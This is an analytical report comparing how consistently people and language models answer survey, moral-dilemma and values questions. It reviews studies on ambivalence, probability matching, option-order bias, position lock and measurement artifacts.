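X stands for whatever pushes a person towards yes or no, such as religion, and b for how much each of these things counts, so Xb is the person's overall lean. Z stands for whatever might make answers more or less predictable, such as how much the person knows, and g for how much each of those things counts. The exponential function, exp, turns Zg into a positive number, the spread of the random part. Dividing the lean by the spread measures the lean relative to the randomness, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Φ gives 0.5 for 0, about 0.84 for 1 and about 0.98 for 2.

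The table gives the flip rate for someone with a lean of 1, assuming the random part is drawn afresh at each interview.

| Spread | Probability of yes | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The test is what makes the spread larger or smaller. If people are uncertain, those who know more should have a smaller spread, so the weight on information in g should be negative. If people are ambivalent, the spread should be larger for those who hold both competing values strongly, and information should not reduce it. Alvarez and Brehm explain that ambivalence comes from "incommensurable" choices, where the things at stake have no common scale. A person who cares about both fetal life and a woman's control over her own body can't find out which matters more by reading about abortion law.

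Alvarez and Brehm attributed the variability in people's answers about abortion to ambivalence, but the variability in answers about racial policy to uncertainty. In the racial policy study, they examined four policy choices and several core beliefs, including individualism, authoritarianism and "modern racism", roughly a resentment of black Americans' demands for equal treatment. Modern racism outweighed the rival beliefs in explaining people's choices. Individuals need not be torn over racial policy, even though few subjects divide Americans more. *Hard Choices, Easy Answers* (Alvarez and Brehm, 2002) develops the approach into a general theory of why some opinions are more volatile than others, and classes euthanasia with abortion as a subject of ambivalent attitudes.

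The method needs only one interview per person, which is an advantage but also its main weakness. Two people might both care strongly about fetal life and women's autonomy, yet one always opposes abortion and the other always supports it, for reasons the survey did not record. The model would predict their answers poorly and could count this as ambivalence. Repeated interviews would show that neither person was wavering.

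Information can also reduce flipping in people who hold values on both sides. In the earlier example, the person with 80% liberal considerations flipped less often when three came to mind instead of one. If better-informed people recall more considerations, as Zaller and Feldman found, the test could misclassify this person as uncertain. The test works best for people who are close to evenly torn, because recalling more considerations doesn't reduce their flipping.

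### Do ambivalent people change their answers more?

If conflicting values make answers unstable, ambivalent people should change their answers more often when asked again. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, review earlier studies and find mixed support for this. They suggest that it depends on how certain people are. People who are sure of a one-sided view should give very stable answers, but people with mixed feelings who trust whichever reaction comes to mind may confidently give opposite answers a few months apart.

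They tested this on registered voters in Florida, who told interviewers in early 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. About 25% gave a different answer the second time, but many of these people moved to or from "neutral" or "don't know". Of the 345 who took a side both times, 41 (12%) switched sides.

Voters who agreed more strongly that they had "mixed feelings and beliefs" about abortion were more likely to change their answer. Each step up the five-point scale of mixed feelings raised the odds of a change by about half among the most certain voters, but made no significant difference among the least certain. Feeling "torn" also predicted change, but its effect did not depend on certainty. This fits the case of the teacher, who had considerations on both sides without feeling any conflict.

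The data can't show whether these voters changed their minds or moved back and forth around the same mixture of feelings. The survey also measured abortion attitudes with only one question, which makes it harder to separate either possibility from measurement error. Luttrell and colleagues had previously found the same interaction in students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, after allowing for measurement error. In those studies, greater certainty made highly ambivalent students change more. The effect in the Florida data was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Ambivalence probably makes answers less stable, at least on abortion, but not reliably enough to infer ambivalence from a changed answer.

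### Unstable answers within a single survey

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that much of the instability would remain even if people had clear preferences and researchers asked good questions. They attribute it to the randomness that comes with having a living brain, which they call "intrinsic human stochasticity" and this report calls intrinsic randomness.

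In their typical survey, respondents answered a question, then three similar ones, then the first one again. Usually the task was to choose between two invented candidates described by randomly selected attributes. The repeat came minutes later, so little could have happened to change anyone's mind. People also didn't seem to remember the question. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeat.

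Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. Jenke and King compared this with a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, which recorded people's choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Because some people dropped out, Jenke and King could only place the share who changed their answer between 11% and 33%, with a midpoint of 22%. Better survey methods had apparently done little to reduce this share in 75 years.

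They explain this well by pointing out that improvements to a question usually remove bias, and bias can shift both answers by the same amount without making them any less alike. To test this directly, they took four questions that the American National Election Survey had improved in 2008, for example by adding missing labels to the answer scale or splitting a question that asked two things at once. They gave some respondents the old wording and others the new. Instability rose slightly on two questions and fell by somewhat more on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

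Stability still depended heavily on the question. When Jenke and King compared eleven widely used questions, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long, seven-point question about environmental regulation. With seven options, moving one place counts as a change, so this figure isn't comparable with the 23%. Even so, the more time a question took to answer, the less stable the answers were. Jenke and King attribute this to the brain producing more randomness when it has more to process. One could just as well call it measurement error, since a simpler question would have produced steadier answers from the same people.

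Carelessness explains some of the rest. People who spent about two seconds on a choice changed their answer about half the time, as they would if choosing at random. The rate fell as people took longer, but it levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds, and carelessness can't easily explain that remaining instability. In an experiment that randomly assigned time limits, instability was about 50% with two seconds and 26% with six. People who had been very preoccupied with their own worries before the survey were also 13 percentage points less stable than those who hadn't been preoccupied at all.

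To check that bots had not contaminated their sample, Jenke and King also had Claude answer as 1,500 simulated respondents with the same demographic and political profiles as the real ones. The simulated answers were far more stable than the human ones. Jenke and King attribute this to the known tendency of language models to give uniform answers.

They offer less evidence against the idea that people lack preferences. They reject it mainly by citing earlier work, including Achen, Erikson and the 2008 averaging study, which could not rule it out.

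### Probability matching

Jenke and King's most direct evidence for randomness comes from eight experiments that told people which candidate was probably better. In the first, respondents read that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B had a one in four chance. They knew nothing else about the candidates and chose between A and B for four separate offices.

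The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of respondents did not follow a fixed rule. Other versions of the experiment made B the better candidate, changed the odds to three in five or nine in ten, or first checked that people had understood the instructions. Across the eight experiments, 45% to 66% of respondents chose "stochastically", with an average of 50.5%. The few people who always chose the worse candidate did not count as stochastic.

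Jenke and King think that many of these people were probability matching, which means choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one. This lowers the chance of making the right choice. If option A has a 70% chance of being better, someone who always chooses A is right 70% of the time, while a matcher, who chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Researchers have nevertheless observed matching in people for decades, as well as in pigeons, fish and bees.

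A matcher's flip rate is 2π(1 − π), or 42% when π is 0.7. If everyone matched and was equally confident, people would have to be about 87% sure which option was better (π ≈ 0.87) to produce the observed flip rate of 23%.

The experiments don't show that everyone matches. If all respondents in the first experiment had matched independently, about 68% would have split their four choices between A and B, but only 45% did. If roughly two-thirds had matched and the rest had always chosen A, the share would have been close to 45%.

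Splitting one's votes is also different from changing one's answer. A respondent might choose A for three offices and B for one, to hedge against the chance that A is worse, and could make the same four choices if asked again the next day. In another version, respondents divided ten votes between the candidates in a single election, and a 7–3 split there need not involve any randomness. The results show that people often don't follow the best strategy even when they know the odds, but they are weaker evidence that the same people would give a different answer if asked the same question again.

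### Do the primes rule out conflicting considerations?

Jenke and King also tested Zaller and Feldman's explanation that people change their answers because different considerations come to mind. If this is right, giving people the same reminder, called a prime, before both questions should make their answers more alike. They tried five primes. One was another choice between candidates, and the others suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, race or gender, or with certain personal qualities. The primes affected people's answers to individual questions, but instability was almost the same as in the control group. They conclude that differences in which considerations come to mind are not a major cause of instability.

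Even if Zaller and Feldman were entirely right, this experiment might have found very little, because a prime can change opinions substantially while barely changing the average flip rate. Suppose half the respondents have a 0.8 chance of saying yes and the other half a 0.2 chance, so everyone's flip rate is 0.32. A prime then raises everyone's chance of saying yes by 0.1. The first group's flip rate falls to 0.18, but the second group's rises to 0.42, so the average is 0.30, only 0.02 lower than before. In a population balanced like this, a prime that raises everyone's chance of saying yes by d reduces the average flip rate by 2d².

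The timing also counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation. If shifting considerations caused most of the instability, we would expect more of it after a month than after a few minutes. The teacher who changed sides had a month to stop thinking about schools, while Jenke and King's respondents saw the question again within minutes, when the same considerations were likely to be on their minds. Yet they flipped about as often as people had over a month in 1948, although choosing between invented candidates is very different from choosing a president.

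Some of Jenke and King's own evidence fits the considerations model rather well. They tracked where people looked each time they answered, and those whose gaze paths differed more between the two occasions were more likely to change their answer. To estimate how much of the difference in gaze paths came from the equipment, they played the tracker the same video of a respondent's face twice, and concluded that at least 60% of the difference came from the people. A respondent who reads mostly about a candidate's experience the first time and mostly about the candidate's age the second is drawing on different considerations, even if no earlier question prompted the change.

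Five primes that mostly concerned candidates are weak evidence about moral issues, because an invented candidate's age hardly sets two deeply held values against each other, as euthanasia can. But primes don't necessarily shift answers more on moral issues. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues on people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. Earlier questions shifted these people's answers by 36 percentage points on defence spending, but by only 4 on abortion. What comes to mind first may matter less on abortion because people have already heard the arguments on both sides.

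People can also be ambivalent without any change in what comes to mind. The woman who changed her answer on job guarantees had much the same considerations in mind at both interviews, so a prime that held them constant would not have made her answers more stable. Jenke and King accept that averaging considerations may itself be a source of intrinsic randomness, so the two accounts are less opposed than they first appear. Probability matching explains how someone with a 60% inclination towards yes can sometimes say no, but it doesn't explain why the inclination is 60%. On euthanasia, the reason could be conflicting values or limited knowledge of the subject.

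## On which issues do models change their answers?

Language models, like people, give steadier answers on some issues than on others. In an early benchmark, Moore and colleagues assembled about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. They had GPT-4 name controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and write several questions about each. The controversial American topics included abortion and gun control, and the uncontroversial ones included national parks and Thanksgiving.

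They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, across different questions on one topic, across translations, and between a multiple-choice answer and a paragraph of arguments on the same question. For each comparison, they found the set of probabilities closest on average to all of the model's answers, then measured how far the answers were from it. The score is 0 if the model gives the same probabilities every time, and reaches its maximum of about 0.46 if the model is certain of yes in half its answers and certain of no in the other half.

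The larger models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. However, people could only answer yes or no, while the models' scores used probabilities. A person who leans 55% towards yes on one question and 45% on the next appears to have reversed completely, but a model that makes the same shift gets an inconsistency score close to 0. Moore and colleagues accept that they probably overestimated human inconsistency.

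### Controversial topics

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across questions on uncontroversial topics, but for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%.

Models' greater consistency on uncontroversial topics may partly reflect how GPT-4 wrote the questions. On uncontroversial American topics, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of questions, compared with 65% on controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore look more consistent about national parks than about gun control. But this imbalance doesn't explain why models were also more consistent across paraphrases of a single question when the topic was uncontroversial, because "yes" means the same thing in every paraphrase.

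GPT-4's labels were also rough. Human annotators considered 77% of its controversial topics controversial, but also 46% of its supposedly uncontroversial ones.

Controversy alone doesn't make a model inconsistent. Women's rights and euthanasia were both on the list of controversial topics, but Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. The human participants were also consistent about women's rights and inconsistent about euthanasia.

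### Before and after post-training

The contrast between topics was much weaker in base models, which have had no post-training. The table shows inconsistency across English questions on the same controversial American topic.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, base version | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
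| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat version's average inconsistency was about 60% higher than the base version's. But the score also counts steady indecision as consistency, so this gap doesn't by itself show that post-training damaged a coherent set of values. Suppose a base model gives yes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three questions about euthanasia, while the chat version gives 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The base model gets the better score because its probabilities are close together. Yet if we ask each question twice at a temperature of 1, the base model's two answers differ about half the time, compared with 10% to 18% of the time for the chat version.

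Other results suggest that base models are consistent mainly in this weak sense. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) also tried base models in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* but left them out of their results because none gave reliable answers. Zhang and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training made a model's answers more similar to one another. Perhaps post-training makes most individual answers more stable but makes them all favour the same side only on some topics. That would explain all three findings, though testing it properly would require repeated samples from both versions on the same questions.

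### Firm answers that point both ways

Ceron and colleagues show how a model can look undecided about an issue without changing its answer to any one question. They took 239 policy statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, and sampled 30 replies to each prompt. A stance passed their test only if its 95% confidence interval excluded both 45% and 55%. By my calculation, passing requires about 22 matching replies out of 30, which still allows a flip rate of 0.39.

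The largest version of Llama 2 passed the test on more than 80% of the statements, and two smaller models passed on about 40%. Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model's stance also stayed the same when the statement was paraphrased or the options were reordered, and reversed when the statement was reversed. On these statements, the larger models' answers clearly favoured a bigger welfare state and a more liberal society, but showed no clear leaning on migration.

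The larger models reliably answered enough migration statements for a stance to show, so their answers must have pointed in different directions. Those answers could still be coherent. A voter who wants to admit more refugees and also to deport rejected applicants faster would look undecided on the same scale. Moore and colleagues' comparison across questions has the same limitation, since someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

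### A stable centre

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for 106 models. They asked each model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They repeated each question in 625 contexts that varied factors such as economic pressure and social norms, for about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores on ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence.

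In one study, "swing" is the fluctuation in a model's answers, and "rigidity" is its tendency to keep returning to particular stances. Each model's answers varied around a stable centre, and for 11 of 21 representative models they varied less than the answers of people in any single country. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with context, while scores for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed.

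This is good evidence that models respond to context more on some values than on others, but weak evidence about flipping, because economic hardship can be a good reason to give a different answer. The stable centre also comes partly from averaging, which made people's answers look steadier too. A model that chose every answer at random would have a very stable centre, in the middle of each scale. A centre well away from the middle suggests a real lean, unless the model tends to give high ratings regardless of the question.

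Zhang and colleagues' evidence from identical prompts comes only from a task of matching emojis to tweets, which has right answers and doesn't test values. Some of their evidence for rigidity comes from the same task, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong emoji, but repeating a mistake like that isn't evidence of a value.

### Across languages

If a model's answers depended mainly on the language of the question, it would be hard to say that the model has values of its own. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested whether this is so for eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. They collected 1.1 million replies in six languages to questions about as many as 105 short stories in which someone does something that may be wrong. For each story, they calculated how often each model's replies took a given side.

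A model's scores in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models' scores in the same language. Scores therefore depended more on the model than on the language. Changing the language still moved a model's score on a story by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models changed their answers most on stories about acceptable behaviour, where the average change was 0.14, compared with 0.09 for contested stories and 0.05 for clear violations. They were steadiest when condemning something plainly wrong, rather than whenever people agreed. However, Huang and colleagues sorted the stories partly by how wrong people had rated the behaviour, and a middling rating can mean either that people disagree or that most of them think the act is slightly wrong.

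Moore and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI, was most consistent in English on American topics. This may be because the models had learned from more English text about American issues. If so, some of the inconsistency elsewhere could come from a lack of information.

### Repeated questions to newer models

Recent models rarely change their answers to ordinary moral questions when the prompt stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave the models some of their prompts three times. When models could answer in a sentence of their own, the three replies disagreed on 2.5% of plainly worded prompts. Two of the three possible pairs differ whenever three replies split, so the flip rate, the share of pairs that differ, was about 1.7%. These figures exclude any prompt on which a reply took both sides or no position. About 15% of all free-sentence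 replies did one or the other, so the figures probably leave out some of the hardest cases.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) sampled 21 replies to each of 240 short moral stories from each of eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A model's 21 replies all agreed on between 175 and 223 of the stories, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave its less common answer four or more times on only ten stories. Huang and Zhang attribute such splits to the model rather than the story, so a story that divides one model's replies may not divide another's.

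A model that gives 21 matching replies could still have a 13% chance of giving the opposite answer each time, which would give a flip rate of 0.23. The stories came from a collection about common-sense morality with agreed answers, so they provide little evidence about issues like euthanasia.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used harder cases, drawn from 20 established dilemmas, some about assisted dying. Ten recent models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a stance between −1 and 1, where 0 means the model rated both equally. Across 24 equivalent ways of asking for the ratings, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14, while its stances on different dilemmas covered the whole scale. The models' yes/no answers varied much more with how the question was asked.

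Huang's statistical model connects these graded stances to yes/no choices. Leaving out any bias from the wording, the probability of choosing the first course is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ / s))

Here θ is the stance, and s measures how gradually the choice changes as the stance moves from one side to the other. If s is 0.1, a model with a stance of 0.3 chooses the first course 95% of the time and has a flip rate of 0.09. At a stance of 0.05, it chooses that course 62% of the time and has a flip rate of 0.47. A model can therefore give firm answers to most questions and still be very unstable on the few where it rates both options about equally.

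### Why controversy doesn't identify the cause

We should expect more flipping on controversial issues whether models lack the relevant values or are ambivalent. Values are more likely to be missing on these issues because pre-training text argues for every side and developers may avoid training the model to favour any of them. Ambivalence is also more likely, because controversial issues tend to set widely held values against each other, and a model that has learned the competing values will give some probability to the answers each one supports.

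Even without a clash of values, uncertainty could make models' answers less stable on controversial issues if questions about those issues more often leave out relevant information. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and the models abandoned those answers more often in professional law and security studies than in mathematics. Moral disputes were also among the less stable subjects, but those questions, like the others, had right answers.

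A model may also be indifferent, which is more likely when neither option is clearly better. Intrinsic randomness affects answers to these questions more, because a small random change can reverse a slight preference but not a strong one.

Measurement error has much the same effect. Suppose a change of wording shifts the model's stance by 0.1 towards the second course. If the stance in the example above starts at 0.05, the probability of choosing the first course falls from 62% to 38%, so the usual answer changes. If it starts at 0.3, the probability falls only from 95% to 88%, and the usual answer stays the same.

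The pattern is evidence against the idea that the format alone determines the answers. A model that always chose the first option would change its answers about both Thanksgiving and euthanasia whenever someone reversed the options. Something about the issue must bring the model close to an even split before a small influence can change its answer.

Models, like people, give steady answers on women's rights and unsteady ones on euthanasia, but they may not do so for the same reason. Models learn from text that people wrote and, in many cases, from ratings that people gave, so they could have picked up this pattern without sharing whatever causes it in people.

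## How much of the flipping does the test itself produce?

Achen blamed vague questions, rather than missing opinions, for most of the instability in people's survey answers. This explanation is easier to test on language models, because a researcher can reverse only the order of the options and ask again as often as necessary. If the answer changes with the order, the test has produced that part of the instability.

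### Changes to the wording and the options

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, most of them small. They altered each question in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, producing 167,400 simulated interviews. Some changes added typing errors, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the whole question. Others reversed the options, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle option, or ended the prompt with a plea not to refuse.

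The table shows the share of questions on which four of the models gave exactly the same spread of answers before and after a change.

| Change | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options reversed | 50% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Middle option added or removed | 60% | 55% | 27% | 3% |
| "Don't know" removed | 73% | 76% | 39% | 11% |
| Plea not to refuse | 82% | 74% | 35% | 11% |

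Paraphrasing the question while also reversing the options had the largest effect on every model but one. A full paraphrase usually had a larger effect than replacing five words with synonyms, and hitting a wrong key had a larger effect than swapping two letters.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the changes, because chance alone can change the spread of answers. A model that gives one of two answers 90% of the time would produce the same count in two sets of 25 tries only about 19% of the time, even if the question stayed the same. The small models answered more randomly, so they would have scored badly even without the changes. Comparing the effects of different changes within one model is safer, since chance affects the results for all of them.

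Chance is a much poorer explanation for the effect of option order. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. One model chose it only 5% more often, but Llama 3.1 (8B) chose it more than twenty times as often.

Researchers who check only paraphrases can miss larger effects. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied several parts of the prompt in personality questionnaires for 13 small open models. In most of these models, changing the instructions or the symbols for the options (from 1–5 to A–E, for example) altered the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models' answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed with spelling differences that have no obvious connection to values, such as whether "God" was capitalized or whether the question used "organisation" or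 "organization".

### Correcting for order and agreement

An earlier paper, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), tested 43 models on 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. To correct for this, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 whatever A stands for, each option in a two-option question averages 0.5.

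After the correction, base models were close to an even split on almost every question. One question asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no.

If the bias had been hiding firm opinions in the models, removing the bias should have revealed them, much as Achen's correction was supposed to reveal people's attitudes, but it revealed almost nothing. However, most of the questions asked about facts such as sex, income and health insurance, for which a model has no true answer. Post-trained models' answers were also further from an even split than base models' answers were, although even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even split than to the American population's answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

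A habit of agreeing can also produce flips, and reordering the options doesn't correct for it. A model with this habit might accept both "euthanasia should be legal" and "euthanasia should be illegal", and a researcher who used the two statements as alternative versions of one question would count this as a flip. Psychologists detect the habit by including items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, an anxious person without this habit might average 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm ones. If a model averages 4 on both, its answers show a tendency to agree rather than anxiety or calm.

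*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this check to 56 models. It attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models on a personality inventory to a general tendency to agree or disagree. The same tendency accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

These percentages would also be high if the models had only mild biases but very similar personalities. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and on two of the five traits their typical bias was about the same as a person's. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about steady answers as well as unsteady ones, because a model that agrees with everything seems to have a firm character when agreement with every item counts toward the same trait.

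### When the first token is not the answer

Many studies don't let the model write out its answer. They look only at how probable each answer letter is as the first token of the reply. Some record the most probable letter as the model's choice. Others, including those by Moore and colleagues and by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, use the probabilities of all the letters.

A post-trained model may not begin its answer with a letter. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02. The researcher compares only the letters and records C. But if the model continues after "Sure", it may answer A, because the probabilities change once "Sure" is part of the text. The model may also begin with a refusal, in which case the researcher records an answer it would not have given.

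*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most probable first letter with their written answers on 414 survey questions about public issues. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. When the prompt included the letter C as a sample answer to show the format, the largest Llama 2's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

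When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers were also steadier than first-token answers in five of six models. Refusals may explain some of this, since a model that always refuses never changes its answer. The gap between the two methods was smaller in larger Llama models, so it is probably less of a problem with current models. It is still a reason to be careful with older findings about unstable values, many of which rest on first-token probabilities.

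### A model that always answers B

Counterbalancing, which means showing the options in both orders and averaging the results, is the standard remedy when a model favours an option because of its position in the list. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that it can hide this bias. They wrote 18 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as loyalty against fairness or bluntness against diplomacy. They posed these in Korean to nine models, which had to reply with a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order.

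Suppose a model always answers B on a dilemma between loyalty and fairness, and each value is option B in 20 of the 40 draws. Each value then gets exactly half the choices, as it would from a model that found the two equally important. Won and colleagues call this position lock. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, choosing the same value in 93% of its draws.

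The average can't distinguish a position lock from an even split, but flip rates can:

| Model | Share choosing loyalty, both orders averaged | Flip rate, same order | Flip rate, order reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers B | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly split between the values | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always chooses loyalty | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often summarize such choices with a measure of how strongly a model commits itself. Won and colleagues used an extremity index:

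extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of draws in which the model chose a particular one of the two values. A model that always chooses the same value on each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits evenly on every dilemma scores 0. Fable 5 scored 0.86 on the dilemma it decided the same way 93% of the time. Position lock also produces a low overall score, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks firm values.

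To check for position lock, the researchers compared a model's most common letter under the two orders and counted the dilemma as locked if it was the same. This can happen by chance. If a model chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin 20 times under each order, each letter would have a 41.2% chance of being the most common, with ties making up the rest. The same letter would therefore be the most common under both orders 2 × 0.412² = 34% of the time, and the model would seem locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus 4.8 on 11, which is more than chance would easily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance.

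Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the extremity index had a correlation of −0.986. Any group of models that differ widely in how often they lock would tend to show a strong negative correlation, because a locked dilemma usually has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index. If a model is locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas, its extremity can't be much higher than 7/18, or 0.39, however firm it is on the other seven. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34, while GPT-5.5, which had no locked dilemmas, scored 0.95. The limit is only approximate, because a model that answers B 20 times in one order and 11 times in the other counts as locked but still scores 0.45 on that dilemma.

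### The same model through different software

Testing the same models under different access conditions gives better evidence. Won and colleagues first accessed Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, and DeepSeek through a general-purpose agent program that left little room for reasoning. They then used the companies' APIs directly, and finally let the models reason before answering.

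| | First program | Direct interface | Direct, with reasoning allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8: extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8: locked dilemmas | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| DeepSeek: extremity | 0.06 | no answer | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek: locked dilemmas | 100% | no answer | 22% |

DeepSeek appeared to have no preference on any of the dilemmas when it was tested through one program, but it had fairly strong preferences on many of them when it was allowed to reason. Those preferences aren't necessarily its true values, but they show that the first result wasn't evidence of neutrality.

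Reasoning can't explain the main change in Opus 4.8. Its extremity almost doubled when Won and colleagues switched from the command-line program to the direct interface, and reasoning was off both before and after. A more likely cause is the hidden instructions that such programs add to the user's prompt. When the researchers added instructions of this general kind, the share of draws in which Opus 4.8 chose a given value moved by an average of 17 percentage points. But their instructions did not reproduce the profile seen with the command-line program, so they can't say exactly what caused the change.

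The added instructions also stopped Opus 4.8 from refusing. Through the direct interface, it had declined to choose in about one in ten draws, sometimes explaining that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. That explanation is more informative than an A or B, but a researcher using the command-line program would not have seen it.

Software for reading the replies can also introduce errors. An early version of the researchers' program treated any A or B anywhere in a reply as the model's choice. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, and in some of them Haiku said it could not reduce the choice to "A or B". The program counted the refusals and hedges as choices, which made Haiku seem to choose the same option consistently on a dilemma it had mostly declined to answer.

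Position lock may be less of a problem in newer models. Claude Opus 5, answering in English, was locked on at most one dilemma and had an extremity between 0.93 and 0.96, even at the two lowest effort settings, where it never reasoned. In Korean, with reasoning allowed, it was locked on three dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.83.

### When different tasks give different values

A model can also seem inconsistent because researchers treat different tasks as measures of the same thing. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. The models rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between two of them, shown in both orders, and wrote their own. They also chose between their own response and the ready-made ones.

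Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the higher-rated response was chosen about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 passed all the researchers' checks for a consistent effect.

Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each model seemed to favour them in each task. The rankings from ratings and from choices had a median correlation of 0.73, while the correlation between ratings and written responses was 0.43. A standard values questionnaire, given separately, had almost no correlation with the written responses (0.04).

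In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about emotional support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. The response GLM-4.7 wrote itself was mostly about legal options, safety and regaining control.

I would not count most of this as flipping. Someone can rate honesty and kindness equally highly and still have to give one up when they conflict, so a rating need not predict a choice. Another difficulty is that other models had to judge which values the written responses expressed. Five ways of judging this often gave different results for the same text, and none of the comparisons with written responses met the researchers' standard for complete enough data. The near-zero correlation might therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models.

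One strong sign of continuity was that all 17 configurations that met the criteria for the last task usually chose their own earlier response over the ready-made ones, even after the order was reversed. This could mean that they had a settled view of the situation, or just that they favored text in their own style.

The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data, though by very different amounts. The most affected configuration chose option A about 66% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always followed the content would choose A exactly half the time. To reach 66%, this configuration must have answered A in both orders on at least 31% of the pairs. Order can affect a model's answers even when it chooses A about 50% of the time, because pairs on which it always answers A can cancel out pairs on which it always answers B.

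### What remains when nothing changes

Recent models mostly repeat their answers when they get the same prompt again, with the order, labels and wording unchanged. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios with two defensible options each, ran every scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero, and found almost no variation. However, temperature zero can hide an almost even split between answers (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Some post-trained models are fairly steady even when each reply is a fresh random draw. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each version of several short case descriptions and found that post-trained models' answers varied less than people's. Base models were much less stable. The human figure presumably includes differences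 between people, so this doesn't show that post-trained models are steadier than any one person.

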